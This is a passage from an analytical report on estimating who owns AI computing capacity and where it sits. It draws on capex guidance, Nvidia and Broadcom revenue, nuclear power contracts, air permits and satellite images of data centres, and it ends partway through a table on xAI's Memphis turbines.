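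### Guidance as an early sign

Companies report capex after they have spent the money. They issue guidance up to a year earlier, which makes it more useful if it is accurate. Meta's guidance is the easiest to check because the company has published a range for the year ahead every January or February since 2023.

| Year | Meta's forecast at the start of the year | Outcome | Outcome against the middle of the range |
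|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $30–33 billion | $28 billion | 11% below |
| 2024 | $30–37 billion | $39 billion | 17% above |
| 2025 | $60–65 billion | $72 billion | 16% above |
| 2026 | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion (October forecast) | 12% above |

Other companies also spent more than forecast once the boom began. Alphabet forecast about $75 billion for 2025 and spent $91.5 billion. Amazon suggested a little over $100 billion and spent $128 billion in cash. Microsoft doesn't publish guidance for the calendar year in January, so the $140 billion for Microsoft in Fitzgerald's January total is an estimate. By October, Microsoft expected about $170 billion.

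Since 2024, the hyperscalers have spent about 10–30% more each year than they forecast in January. That gap reflects three years in which demand for AI kept exceeding the companies' expectations, and it could reverse in a slump. In 2023 Meta spent less than it had forecast, and neither figure indicated how many AI chips the industry was buying.

Late in the year, spending so far can show whether a company's guidance is still realistic. The four companies had spent over $515 billion by the end of September 2026. Subtracting the published figures for the other three leaves about $179 billion for Amazon, so its $220 billion forecast allows only about $41 billion for the fourth quarter. It spent nearly twice that in the third quarter alone. The forecast covers only cash spending, so leases add a few billion dollars of room, but Amazon will overshoot unless it suddenly slows down. Alphabet, by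 contrast, would need to spend $63–73 billion in the fourth quarter to reach its forecast range, up from $51 billion in the third.

Spending below forecast is harder to interpret than spending above it. Microsoft had expected to spend $50 billion in the third quarter and spent $45.2 billion. In CNA's *Microsoft's cloud growth, cash flow offer respite from AI spending fears*, Jonathan Neilson, who runs the company's investor relations, blames outside suppliers for delivering capacity late and denies that plans have changed. Microsoft then cut its forecast for the year by $5 billion. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) reports that Hood gave the same reason and forecast more than $50 billion for the next quarter, which fits a delay better than a decision to spend less. The capex figure was therefore evidence about other companies' construction schedules as much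 as about Microsoft's intentions.

Alphabet has promised a significant increase in spending for 2027, and Amazon has promised "meaningfully more". In August Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, forecast that the five largest hyperscalers would spend about $1.3 trillion in 2027, almost exactly another 70% on top of Epoch's $770 billion. Nvidia sells the chips and gains from such expectations, so her forecast shouldn't count as independent confirmation of the trend.

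### If companies report twice a year

All of this depends on quarterly accounts, and the SEC wants to let companies report every six months instead. In July 2026 the CFA Institute, a professional body for investment analysts, and two other organisations warned that this would widen the gap between what insiders and outsiders know (Almazora, 2026, *SEC's quarterly reporting retreat meets an investor revolt*). In late November the law firm A&O Shearman wrote in *The SEC's Public Company Agenda* (2026) that several significant changes to disclosure were still proposals, with final rules expected in early 2027. On that timetable, the hyperscalers' accounts for the end of 2026 should still include separate quarterly figures. The firm also doubts that the reforms as a whole will last, because a new president could reverse them.

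The first effect of half-yearly reports would be that observers learn about spending later. Servers that arrive in early January now appear in the accounts at the end of April, about four months later. With half-yearly reports, they would appear at the end of July, about seven months later. Chips are usually first used three months after they are sold, so a cluster could run for four months before its cost appeared even in a company-wide total.

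Half-yearly reporting would also give less detail about changes of direction. Epoch fitted its growth rate to 11 quarterly totals, and the same period contains only five complete half-years. In late 2024 Microsoft slowed its building, gave up gigawatts of leases and told investors to expect slower growth in capital spending, then reversed that guidance a quarter later. A pause and a recovery that close together might not show up in a single half-yearly figure.

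Companies would probably still announce some quarterly numbers, because investors would press for them. But those announcements would use each company's own definition of capex and lack the SEC's standard tags, which come with the filings. Nvidia could also switch to half-yearly reports. Comparing its sales with its customers' spending exposed the shift to AI in 2023, and analysts would then be able to make that comparison only twice a year.

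## 2024 to 2026: from chip sales to chip owners

A buyer's capital spending covers buildings, warehouses and every kind of computer, but nearly all of Nvidia's revenue comes from data-centre equipment, most of it for AI. Analysts can therefore start with Nvidia's revenue and divide it by the price of each type of chip to estimate how many it sold. They then allocate those chips among the buyers using whatever Nvidia and its customers disclose. In 2024 the public evidence for who bought the chips was little more than a few analysts' estimates and one company's purchase plan. By 2026 Epoch AI had a reconciled set of shares for the largest buyers, and some chip suppliers were naming their customers.

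### From revenue to chips

Nvidia splits its data-centre revenue into "compute", which is mostly chips and servers, and "networking", which is the cables and switches that connect them. Only compute matters for counting chips. The inputs that Epoch AI has published are enough to estimate how many H100 and H200 chips, the generation known as Hopper, Nvidia sold in the financial year that ended in January 2025:

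1. Start with compute revenue of $102.3 billion and subtract about $2 billion for software and cloud services.
2. Subtract 13%, or $13 billion, for the H20, a slower chip that Nvidia designed for China to comply with American export rules.
3. Subtract $11 billion for the first sales of Blackwell, the next generation.
4. Divide the remaining $76 billion by an average price of $28,200, which gives about 2.7 million chips.

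Epoch's full model, which works quarter by quarter, gives about the same number for 2024. The price is the weakest input. Epoch's price range for that year is $25,000 to $32,000, which would put the estimate between 2.4 and 3.1 million.

Published chip prices differ partly because they cover different things. In 2023 the research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that the eight chips in an H100 server cost about $24,000 each, but the complete server cost about $34,000 per chip. Nvidia sells only a minority of its servers fully assembled, so its revenue per chip should be closer to the lower figure. Blackwell chips are harder to price because most go into racks of 72, and the rack price includes networking equipment that Nvidia counts separately. SemiAnalysis's rack prices come to $44,000–49,000 per chip, and Epoch uses $33,000–42,000.

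In late 2025 Nvidia provided a check on Epoch's model. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said that the company had sold 4 million Hoppers and 3 million Blackwells outside China by October. His slide gave 6 million Blackwells because it counted the two pieces of silicon in each package as separate chips. Epoch's model estimated 4.3 million Hoppers and 2.54 million Blackwells. Its total is only about 2% too low, but its Blackwell count is 15% too low, possibly because the model assigns some revenue to the wrong generation.

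The check is not fully independent. In January 2026 Epoch AI (2026) found that a bug had made its code use higher prices than intended. Fixing it pushed the Hopper count above Nvidia's figure, so Epoch raised its price assumptions to bring the count back down.

### Dividing the chips among buyers

In January 2024 Meta said it planned to buy 340,000 Hoppers that year, which would have been about an eighth of all those sold. Meta never confirmed whether it bought that many. Late in the year the research firm Omdia published counts for five buyers: 485,000 for Microsoft, 224,000 for Meta, 196,000 for Amazon, 169,000 for Google and 125,000 for Oracle. Omdia's count for Meta was a third below Meta's plan.

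Omdia's counts for the five companies add up to 1.2 million chips, or 44% of the 2.7 million in Epoch AI's estimate. Nvidia's statements imply that these companies bought closer to 55–60%. Epoch suggests that Omdia may have counted only part of the year, so Epoch uses only the proportions between the companies, not the totals. On that basis Microsoft accounted for 18% of Nvidia's revenue and Meta for 8.4%, close to the 19% and 9.3% that Bloomberg's analysts estimated separately.

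These are shares of all Nvidia's revenue, including sales of gaming chips, which hyperscalers don't buy. Data centres brought in about 88% of the total, so each company's share of data-centre revenue is higher. Epoch averages the estimates and divides by 0.88, which gives 21% for Microsoft, 11% for Meta, and 8% each for Amazon and Google.

Epoch then adjusted these shares to fit Nvidia's statements. For most quarters of 2025, Nvidia said that "large cloud service providers" made up about half of its data-centre revenue. Epoch takes this to mean Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle, but not Meta, which had no cloud business. The analysts' shares for the first three add up to only 37%, which would leave Oracle with 13%, more than Meta had. Epoch concluded that the cloud companies' shares must have grown since 2024, so it raised Amazon and Google to about 9% each and put Oracle at 7–8%.

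The capex check described in the previous section raised Meta's estimated share to about 13%. Epoch also tried estimating purchases directly from capex, which gave about 11% for Meta and 18% for Microsoft. Those results support the general size of the shares, but not the increase in Meta's.

| Buyer | Omdia's count of Hoppers, 2024 | Share of Nvidia's data-centre revenue, 2024 | Share, 2025 | Rough purchases from Nvidia, January–September 2025 |
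|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 485,000 | 21% | 21% | 1.4 million H100e |
| Meta | 224,000 | 11% | 13% | 0.9 million H100e |
| Amazon | 196,000 | 8% | 9% | 0.6 million H100e |
| Google | 169,000 | 8% | 9% | 0.6 million H100e |
| Oracle | 125,000 | 5% | 7–8% | 0.5 million H100e |

Only Oracle's figure in the last column is Epoch's own. The others scale it up by each company's share of revenue.

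Oracle's share is the least certain of the five because few analysts covered the company, but it can be checked against an estimate for one of its data centers. Epoch estimates that Stargate Abilene had about 250,000 H100e installed by September 2025. That is around half of what Oracle had bought that year, which is plausible for its largest site.

### Correcting for the discount

A company's share of Nvidia's revenue isn't quite its share of the chips, because the biggest buyers pay less. SemiAnalysis reports that hyperscalers pay 5–10% less for servers than smaller cloud companies do, and Epoch AI corrects its counts for this. Let P be the full price, d the discount, and h the hyperscalers' share of the market. Hyperscalers pay P(1 − d) and everyone else pays P, so the average price is:

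h × P(1 − d) + (1 − h) × P = P(1 − h×d)

Dividing the hyperscalers' spending by this average price gives too few chips, because they actually paid less. The correction is the average price divided by the hyperscalers' price:

P(1 − h×d) ÷ P(1 − d) = (1 − h×d)/(1 − d)

For h = 0.5, the results are:

- d = 0.05: 0.975 ÷ 0.95 = 1.026
- d = 0.10: 0.95 ÷ 0.90 = 1.056

Microsoft's 21% of revenue therefore corresponds to 21.6% to 22.2% of the chips. In this formula h is a share of chips, while Nvidia's 50% is a share of revenue, and allowing for that lowers the second result from 1.056 to 1.053. The correction adds about one percentage point at most to Microsoft's share, which is less than the gap between Epoch's 21% and the 18% from its capex model.

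### Customers that only assemble the servers

Nvidia's SEC filings also give the share of its revenue that comes from each of its largest customers, without naming them. Most of these customers are not the companies that will run the chips. Nvidia sells much of its hardware to manufacturers such as Foxconn, Dell and Supermicro, which build it into servers for resale. Accounting rules let Nvidia record a sale when the goods reach its immediate customer, so if Microsoft orders servers from Foxconn, Nvidia counts Foxconn as the customer.

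About 20% of Nvidia's revenue in the year to January 2026 came from companies headquartered in Taiwan, and Epoch AI presumes that much of this came from Foxconn. Nvidia estimates that 76% of the data-centre revenue from its Taiwanese customers was for end customers in the United States and Europe. The remaining 24% equals roughly 5% of Nvidia's total revenue.

Nvidia has to estimate who the end customers are, using purchase orders, product specifications and its own sales data. Epoch presumes Nvidia worked out its 50% figure for large cloud providers the same way. If so, the most important number in the reconciliation is an estimate, though Nvidia is much better placed to make it than any outsider.

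Data on the first sale also don't show delays or diversions. Nvidia may attribute chips to a hyperscaler in one quarter even though the assembled servers arrive in the next. Some chips never reach the customer Nvidia expected, and most of the chips smuggled into China appear to pass through server assemblers or small Asian cloud companies.

### Nvidia's November 2026 split

By late 2026 Nvidia was giving dollar amounts instead of a rounded percentage. In the quarter to October 2026, "hyperscale" customers accounted for $60.1 billion, or 56%, of its data-centre revenue. The other $47.5 billion came from AI clouds, industrial companies and other businesses, which together bought almost three times as much as a year earlier, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026).

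The new figures aren't directly comparable with the old ones, because the new hyperscale category almost certainly includes more than Nvidia's top five customers. The growth rates imply that hyperscale customers accounted for about $35 billion of $51 billion in data-centre revenue in the same quarter of 2025, or 69%. For the following quarter, Nvidia said its top five customers made up slightly over 50% of data-centre revenue and had spent more than before. Total data-centre revenue grew 22% that quarter, so if the five customers' share had fallen from 69% to, say, 53%, their spending would have gone down.

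If those five companies had made up the whole category and split its purchases in the same proportions as in 2025, Microsoft would have bought about $21 billion of Nvidia equipment in the quarter, Meta $13 billion, and Amazon and Google $9 billion each. The category probably includes other companies, so these figures are more likely to be too high than too low.

Estimating the number of chips from revenue is also harder when a new generation starts shipping. Vera Rubin, Blackwell's successor, brought in nearly $20 billion of the quarter's revenue in its first quarter of production shipments. Analysts need a separate price estimate for it, and they took some time to arrive at one for Blackwell.

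In the same results, Nvidia reported $390 billion of commitments to its own suppliers, up from $119 billion six months earlier, mainly because of long-term contracts for memory. It expects to fulfil $203 billion of them in the financial year that ends in January 2028. These commitments are an early indication of future supply and suggest that sales will keep growing fast, but they don't show who will buy the chips.

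### When the buyer designs the chip

Nvidia's accounts leave out the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves. We can still estimate Google's spending on its chips, called TPUs, from the accounts of Broadcom, which handles their physical design, arranges their manufacturing and sells them to Google. Broadcom had about $20 billion of AI chip revenue in its 2025 financial year. Roughly 65% of that was for custom chips, and Epoch AI attributes around 90% of the custom-chip revenue to Google, which comes to about $12 billion.

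The split between Broadcom's customers is easier to see for 2024 because Meta disclosed what it paid Broadcom, about $987 million. Meta had to report the figure because Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, sits on its board. Subtracting it from Broadcom's custom-chip revenue leaves $7–7.5 billion for Google.

Epoch had no market price for TPUs, so it estimated one from the cost of production. It added up the costs of silicon, memory, packaging and other parts, then divided the total by one minus Broadcom's profit margin. A seventh-generation TPU costs Broadcom $4,600–5,500 to produce. At a 60% margin, that implies a price of $11,500–13,750, and Epoch's median estimate is $12,000. Other analysts' figures range from $8,000 to $13,000.

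The mix of models matters even more. Epoch puts the price of the cheaper v6e at $4,100, so $1 billion buys about 244,000 of those chips or 83,000 seventh-generation ones. In January 2026 Epoch revised its assumptions about Broadcom's margins and when each model replaced the last. The revision raised its estimate of the number of TPUs by only 5%, but its estimate of their computing capacity by 36%.

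Amazon's Trainium chips are even harder to count from sellers' accounts, because Amazon designs them through its own subsidiary, Annapurna Labs, and outside firms play a smaller part than Broadcom does for Google. Epoch first estimated the total at 2.5 million. It had evidence of about a million Trainium2 chips at two of Amazon's data centres for Anthropic, and scaled this up to cover the rest of Amazon's fleet. In February 2026 Amazon said it had 1.4 million, which made Epoch's estimate nearly 80% too high. Epoch switched to Amazon's figure the next month.

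In-house chips also make spending a poor guide to computing power. SemiAnalysis estimates that a Trainium2 costs about $4,000, and the chip has two thirds of an H100's peak speed. At that cost, $1 billion buys Trainium2s totaling about 167,000 H100e. The same money would buy 40,000 H100s at $25,000 each, or Blackwells totaling about 68,000 H100e at $37,000 each. An analyst who assumed Amazon's chips cost as much as Nvidia's would badly underestimate Amazon's computing capacity.

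### When suppliers name the buyer

Until 2025 analysts could assign every TPU to Google, because Google rented them out but did not sell them. In September 2025 Broadcom announced a new custom-chip customer with orders of about $10 billion but didn't name it. Counterpoint Research's *Custom XPUs Driving Broadcom's Growth into 2026 and Beyond* took the buyer to be OpenAI, a reasonable guess because OpenAI was also working with Broadcom. In December Broadcom's CEO, Hock Tan, said the buyer was Anthropic and the order was for Google's TPUs (SiliconANGLE, 2025). SemiAnalysis, which tracks orders through the supply chain, says it told clients in early September that Anthropic would be a large outside buyer of TPUs.

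Anthropic's orders from Broadcom had reached $21 billion by early 2026, according to Epoch AI. That would buy 1.75 million TPUs at $12,000 a chip. But Tan described the work for Anthropic in 2026 as one gigawatt of computing, which Epoch converts to about 600,000 chips, or about $35,000 each. The most likely explanation for the higher price is that Anthropic is buying complete racks with networking equipment. Epoch assumes that computing equipment costs $26 billion per gigawatt, so $21 billion would pay for about 0.8 GW, which is close to Tan's figure.

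According to a press report, Oracle would spend $40 billion on 400,000 Nvidia chips for Abilene, or $100,000 per chip. Epoch AI estimates that racks of that type typically cost less than $50,000 per chip, including networking, so 400,000 chips should cost about $20 billion. The reported $40 billion also exceeds Oracle's entire capex for the four quarters to November 2025, which was about $35 billion. The number of chips fits the site, so the error is more likely in the dollar figure.

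By mid-2026 Broadcom was giving investors much more detail. In MarketBeat's *Broadcom Q2 2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026), Tan lists a further 5 GW of TPU capacity for Anthropic from 2027, a commitment to deploy 1.3 GW for OpenAI in 2027, and a first order of 1 GW from Meta, with deliveries from the second half of 2027. Two other customers, which he didn't name, had placed orders worth $6 billion. Disclosures like these can come a year or more before the chips are delivered, far earlier than any revenue figure. But they are a supplier's promises to its investors, based on what customers have agreed to, and deliveries may fall short.

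In September Tan said that shipments of TPUs for Google and Anthropic were already increasing, according to Constellation Research's *Broadcom reports strong Q3, sees AI chip revenue accelerating in Q4*. He forecast $21.7 billion of AI chip revenue for the next quarter, more than Broadcom earned from AI chips in its entire 2025 financial year. Epoch AI's *AI chips* puts Broadcom's TPU shipments in the third quarter of 2026 at about 800,000 chips, or 2 million H100e.

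Even a company named as the buyer of chips may not own them. In June, Broadcom worked with the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone to close $35 billion in financing for Anthropic's first gigawatt, according to CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results*. Anthropic ordered the chips and will use them, but an outside investor may own some or all of them.

Matching percentages can sometimes identify an unnamed buyer. The Chinese chip designer Cambricon said that one customer accounted for 79.1% of its revenue in 2024. Separate reports said that the internet company ByteDance bought about 20,000 of Cambricon's main AI chip, and Epoch AI calculates from Cambricon's annual report that Cambricon made about 25,000 that year. ByteDance's share of the chips would be about 80%, which makes it the obvious candidate.

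### The ownership picture and its errors

Epoch AI estimates that the five hyperscalers held about 71% of the world's AI computing capacity across all chip types at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Their share of Nvidia's chips alone is lower, around 60%, because the overall figure includes Google's and Amazon's in-house chips.

The next largest owners had far less capacity. At the end of 2025, CoreWeave had roughly 850,000 H100e and xAI had about 550,000. CoreWeave's share prospectus makes its capacity easier to estimate than most. Epoch AI estimates that xAI had between a seventh and a quarter as much Nvidia capacity as each of the four biggest hyperscalers, which implies that each of the four had 2.2 to 3.9 million H100e from Nvidia.

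About a quarter of the computing capacity Nvidia has sold has no clear owner. Smaller cloud companies, of which there are dozens, probably hold most of it. It also includes projects backed by governments outside the United States, which Nvidia calls "sovereign AI". These made up about 15% of its data-centre revenue in 2025, though private companies own most of them. Some owners can be identified, such as Tesla, which disclosed 120,000 H100e of training capacity. For the rest, the sales method shows that the chips exist but not who has them, which is a serious gap for anyone looking for a builder that wants to stay hidden.

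Epoch AI gives 90% confidence intervals for its ownership estimates. The ranking of the biggest Nvidia buyers is more reliable than the count for any one of them, because part of the uncertainty is about how many chips Nvidia sold in total. If that number is higher than expected, the estimates for both Microsoft and Meta rise. Meta could therefore be very unlikely to own more than Microsoft even if their intervals overlap.

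The intervals also don't cover ordinary mistakes. In April 2026 Epoch AI (2026) found that it had counted Oracle's Nvidia chips twice, because it had not subtracted them from the "Other" category. This had inflated the world total by around a million H100e, or 5%, which is more than CoreWeave's entire fleet. The Trainium error was a little smaller, about 700,000 H100e, but it distorted the estimate for a single company far more. Nobody outside Amazon could have corrected it with confidence until Amazon published a number.

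Epoch AI's estimates count chips by owner, so chips that a cloud company rents out are assigned to that company. OpenAI and Anthropic therefore barely appear, although they use much of what Microsoft, Oracle, Amazon and Google own. In September 2026 Epoch AI began publishing separate estimates of how much capacity five leading AI developers use, including OpenAI and Anthropic.

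## 2024 to 2026: power contracts and local permits

Company accounts and chip sales show roughly how much equipment Microsoft buys but not where it goes, because investors accept company-wide totals. A county, however, has to know which land a developer wants to build on, a state agency has to know where the exhaust will come out, and a utility has to know where to run the power line.

Large electricity contracts also name places. The place is a power plant, though, and it may be hundreds of miles from the buyer's computers.

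### Nuclear power for data centres

The text of a power purchase agreement (PPA) usually stays private, but the announcement tends to give the plant, capacity in megawatts, contract length and start date. Since 2024, the hyperscalers have signed several PPAs with owners of nuclear plants.

| Buyer and seller | Plant | Megawatts | Length | Announced | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
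| Microsoft, Constellation | Crane (formerly Three Mile Island 1), Pennsylvania | 835 | 20 years | September 2024 | Restart due in the second half of 2027 |
| Amazon, Talen | Susquehanna, Pennsylvania | Up to 1,920 | 17 years | June 2025, replacing a 2024 deal | Current; full volume due by 2032 |
| Meta, Constellation | Clinton, Illinois | 1,121 | 20 years | June 2025 | Starts in June 2027 |
| Amazon, Constellation | Calvert Cliffs, Maryland | 690 | 20 years | Third quarter of 2026 | Plant expansion due 2030–2032 |

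The undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island closed in 2019 for economic reasons. Its owner, Constellation, decided to restart it after Microsoft agreed to buy its power. The reactor's output will go to the grid, according to the US Department of Energy's *EDF Project* page, which describes a $1 billion federal loan for the restart. There will be no direct line to a Microsoft building. BIC Magazine reports that Microsoft wants the energy to help match, with carbon-free power, what its data centres use in PJM, the grid that serves much of the Mid-Atlantic and part of the Midwest. The contract is good evidence that Microsoft expects to use a lot of electricity in that region for two decades, but it doesn't show which campus will use it or whether that campus is new.

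The contract's start date is just as loosely tied to any data centre. In March 2026 Reuters reported a PJM analysis suggesting that the plant might not connect to the grid until 2031, according to Nuclear News' *Constellation seeks FERC help with Crane restart* (2026). Constellation kept its 2027 target. In June the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) let the company move 760 MW of connection rights to the reactor from a plant in Philadelphia (World Nuclear News' *NRC and FERC boosts for Crane Clean Energy Center project*, 2026). The American Nuclear Society's *Second-quarter updates from Constellation* gives the second half of 2027 as the expected restart. If the date had slipped to 2031, Microsoft's data centres could have kept drawing power from the grid until then. The reactor's old licence, which Constellation wants to use again, expires in 2034 (World Nuclear News' *NRC completes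 environmental review of Crane restart*, 2026), so about 13 of the 20 contract years also depend on an extension.

In 2024 Amazon bought a 960 MW data-centre campus from the power producer Talen. The campus had a direct connection to the Susquehanna nuclear plant, according to World Nuclear News' *New supply agreement expands Talen-Amazon partnership*. The announcement identified the buyer, the location and the planned size. FERC then rejected an agreement that would have let the plant send more power straight to the campus. In June 2025 Talen Energy (2025) announced a new contract for up to 1,920 MW. This power travels over the ordinary grid, and Amazon can use it at other sites in Pennsylvania. Power Magazine's *Talen, Amazon Launch $18B Nuclear PPA* values the contract at $18 billion over 17 years. The new contract covers up to twice as many megawatts as the campus but is much weaker evidence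 of where Amazon is building than the 2024 purchase.

Meta's contract with the Clinton plant is weaker evidence still. The reactor has run since 1987, and Meta's money will replace a state subsidy that expires in May 2027. Foley & Lardner's *Constellation and Meta PPA* calls the deal a "virtual" power purchase agreement (PPA). Under such a contract, the plant typically keeps selling its power into the market, and the buyer and seller settle the difference between the market price and an agreed one. McGuireWoods, which advised Constellation, also describes the plant as continuing to supply the grid. In August 2025, Constellation's *Central Illinois Rallies to Celebrate a New Era for the Clinton* reported a ceremony at the plant to welcome Meta, but the contract doesn't begin until June 2027.

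Amazon's 2026 deal with Constellation openly separates the two functions. Asianet Newsable's *Constellation Energy Raises 2026 Earnings Outlook After Q3 Beat* describes a 690 MW contract and a separate retail agreement to supply Amazon's operations in PJM. Only 190 MW of the 690 MW will come from new capacity at Calvert Cliffs. Across all four contracts, roughly 1,000 of the 4,566 MW would come from new or restarted generation, and the rest from reactors that were already running.

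These contracts set only an upper limit on what a company can run with the power. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, an Amazon site at its peak typically draws about 1.2 times as much power as its computing equipment. If Amazon used all 1,920 MW from Talen for AI, it could run 1,600 MW of computing equipment. At Epoch's $38 billion per gigawatt, that capacity would cost about $61 billion to build and equip, compared with $18 billion for 17 years of electricity. Because power is cheap compared with the chips it runs, a company risks fairly little by contracting for more than it turns out to need.

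Sellers can also withhold the buyer's name. In November 2026 Talen sold 750 MW of capacity (a promise to have that much generation available) from its Guernsey plant for seven years starting in 2029. It described the customer only as an "investment grade counterparty", according to Power Online's *Talen Signs 750 MW Long-Term Capacity Agreement* (2026), so the buyer could be a hyperscaler or an ordinary utility.

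### What the local files contain

The earliest local record of a planned data centre is often a rezoning request. Talen asked a Pennsylvania county to rezone farmland near its Montour gas plant for data centres. All three commissioners voted no in February 2026, but Talen still plans to sign a 1 GW data-centre contract for 2028, according to Good (2026), a reporter at S&P Global. The request revealed the location of a possible gigawatt campus long before any construction, but it doesn't prove that the campus will be built.

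Air permits are the most useful documents for estimating power. Nearly every data centre has diesel backup generators, and because they pollute, the developer normally needs a permit that lists the number of generators and the size of each. A developer that burns gas on site needs a permit for its turbines too. The application files often also include blueprints, the number of buildings, the address and the owner's name. Building and water permits can provide other details, and many local governments put all of these documents in searchable online databases.

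In a tax-abatement agreement, a local government gives up part of a developer's property tax in return for a promised investment. The agreement has to describe the project, so it usually names the developer and what it will build. Epoch used one as a source on Crusoe's Goodnight data centre.

Utilities and grid operators publish less, but their disclosures can be precise. In 2024 the grid operator MISO, which covers much of the central United States, reported announcements of large new loads, many of them data centres. For xAI's Colossus site, Memphis's utility marked an existing 8 MW substation and a future 150 MW one on a satellite photo, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*. In May 2025 the utility announced that xAI was receiving 150 MW and had asked for another 150 MW.

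None of these documents includes a chip count, so analysts estimate a site's computing capacity by first estimating its power and then working out which chips the owner was probably installing at the time. Epoch bases the second step on its estimates of chip ownership, described in the previous section, so errors in those estimates carry over into its figure for each site.

### Turning generators into megawatts

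Take a made-up air permit that lists 120 diesel generators of 2.5 MW each:

1. Multiply to get the total backup capacity: 120 × 2.5 MW = 300 MW.
2. Assume that the backup could carry the whole site at its busiest, so the site's total power is also 300 MW.
3. Divide by the ratio of total power to IT power. For a hyperscaler, at 1.2, this gives 250 MW of IT power. For other companies, at 1.4, it gives 214 MW.

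The second step fails when a site's backup capacity is much lower than its peak power. Epoch AI warns that this is sometimes the case, and increasingly so for the largest AI data centres. The likely reason is that a training run, unlike a bank's payment system, can stop and resume from a saved copy. If the 300 MW in the example covered only a third of the site, the real total would be 900 MW, three times the estimate. The method is therefore least reliable for the largest sites, which matter most, and tends to underestimate their power.

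Permits can also overstate a site's capacity. They may include spare generators, or generators for a later phase that the developer never builds. Epoch calls permits one of the most reliable sources about future plans but notes that schedules and sizes change. For example, Microsoft paused construction of the second phase of its Fairwater campus in Wisconsin in January 2025, and the documents already on file would not have shown the pause.

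Analysts use satellite and aerial images to check the paperwork against what the developer has built. The most useful things to count are the cooling units outside the buildings, because nearly all the electricity that goes into a chip comes out as heat. Epoch's model uses the number and size of the fans to estimate how much heat the equipment can remove, then converts this into IT power. One large gap in this method is that Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious fans outside, so analysts have to rely more on permits and company statements for those sites.

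The images can also be used to check developers' announcements. Khazna, a data-centre company in the United Arab Emirates, said in October 2024 that its 100 MW site in Ajman would be operating by the third quarter of 2025. In April 2025 it said the steel structures were complete, but the Federation of American Scientists found unfinished foundations in an image from earlier that month. Khazna may have meant something narrower by "steel structures". By April it had also moved completion of the first phase to December 2026, which fitted the images much better.

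### How well Epoch's database does

Epoch's public database of AI data centres is the most thorough test of these methods so far. Its researchers collect permits, company statements and images for each site, estimate the power from each kind of evidence and compare the results. At Stargate Abilene, estimates from six sources ranged from 139 to 190 MW of total power per building, and the researchers settled on 147 MW. For eight buildings, that comes to 1,176 MW, close to the 1.2 GW in press reports.

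A Google site in Omaha, Nebraska, allowed a cleaner comparison. In an image of one building, the researchers counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and their model gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. A permit document listed the flow of water through the cooling towers as 144,480 gallons a minute. By an industry rule of thumb, three gallons a minute make one "ton" of cooling, and for cooling towers one ton is 4,396 watts:

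144,480 ÷ 3 = 48,160 tons, and 48,160 × 4,396 W = 211.7 MW

The two figures differ by less than 1%, but both are for cooling capacity, which isn't the same as IT power. At a cooling-to-IT ratio of 1.2, 210 MW of cooling would suggest at least 175 MW of computers in the building. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* gives only 79 MW for each building, and 237 MW for the three now in use. Google may have installed spare towers or may run its towers well below their limit. The match shows that Epoch can estimate cooling capacity from an image very accurately, but estimating IT power from cooling capacity is much less certain.

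The same model gave a badly wrong estimate for one building at Fairwater. Epoch mistook the building's air-cooled condensers for evaporative towers, which cool by evaporating water, and got 1.5 GW. Air-cooled condensers remove much less heat for their size. The researchers noticed the error because 1.5 GW was unrealistic for a building that size. Without a permit to compare against, they would have found it much harder to notice a believable error, such as 400 MW instead of 250 MW.

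Epoch estimates that its figure for a site's IT power is within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80% of the time. For an estimate of 500 MW, that means a true value between about 357 and 700 MW. This twofold range is half as wide as the one for converting a project's price into chips. The accuracy claim is weakly tested, because Epoch had the true cooling capacity in only two cases and adjusted the model using the same reference data that it later compared the model with. In those comparisons, the model's results were between 77% and 118% of the reference values. The estimates could easily be less accurate for new sites, especially ones with unfamiliar equipment.

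Forecasts of opening dates are a separate test, because they depend on construction schedules as well as size. In November 2025, Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) forecast that Abilene would pass 1 GW of total power in July 2026. That takes seven buildings at 147 MW each, and the seventh started only around the beginning of November 2026, so the forecast was about four months early. A four-month error matters little for estimating next year's world total, but it would matter to an inspector who needed to arrive before the chips were switched on.

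When Epoch AI's database opened in November 2025, it covered 13 American sites with about 15% of the AI computing capacity that suppliers had delivered worldwide. By September 2026 it covered 86 sites with 44%, and on 3 December 2026 Epoch put the share at 46%, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. The interval is wide because Epoch estimates both the capacity at the sites and the world total, which it bases on its work on chip sales.

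The missing half isn't necessarily hidden, because Epoch mostly leaves out data centres that opened before 2024, although many of them hold AI chips. It also prioritises large sites and covers the United States better than other places, many of which publish no permits. China is the most important example, and a later section covers it. A treaty inspector would worry more about a large new site among the unlisted ones, which a coverage percentage can't rule out.

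Some sites can't be tracked through a single address and permit. Meta's Prometheus data centre in New Albany, Ohio, combines weatherproof tents, rented space and Meta's own buildings, according to beSpacific's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. It began in 2017 as an ordinary data centre, and Meta turned it towards AI only in 2025, GlobeSt reports, so its original permits would have been a poor guide to its present use. Epoch based its estimate for the site on land-use maps, gas-turbine permits and images of the cooling equipment. While looking for parts of Prometheus, Epoch's researchers found Amazon and Microsoft sites in the same business park that they hadn't known about.

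### Thirty-five turbines in Memphis

xAI's first data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, shows how far the paperwork can fall behind. The city's chamber of commerce announced the project in June 2024, and xAI soon began installing gas turbines to supplement the limited grid power. In August the Southern Environmental Law Center (SELC), a legal group that opposes the turbines, asked the county health department for any permits. The department had none. Colossus opened that month, and xAI applied for an air permit the following January, for 15 turbines.

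The Southern Environmental Law Center's *Inside Memphis' fight against xAI* gives the later dates for Memphis and for the power plant xAI built across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, to supply its second data centre, Colossus 2. Two releases from the environmental law group Earthjustice add the Southaven counts.

| Date and site | In the permit file | On the ground |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024, Memphis | Nothing | Residents report turbines |
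| April 2025, Memphis | Application for 15 | 35 turbines, more than 30 of them running |
| July 2025, Memphis | Permit for 15 | xAI has taken the unpermitted turbines away |
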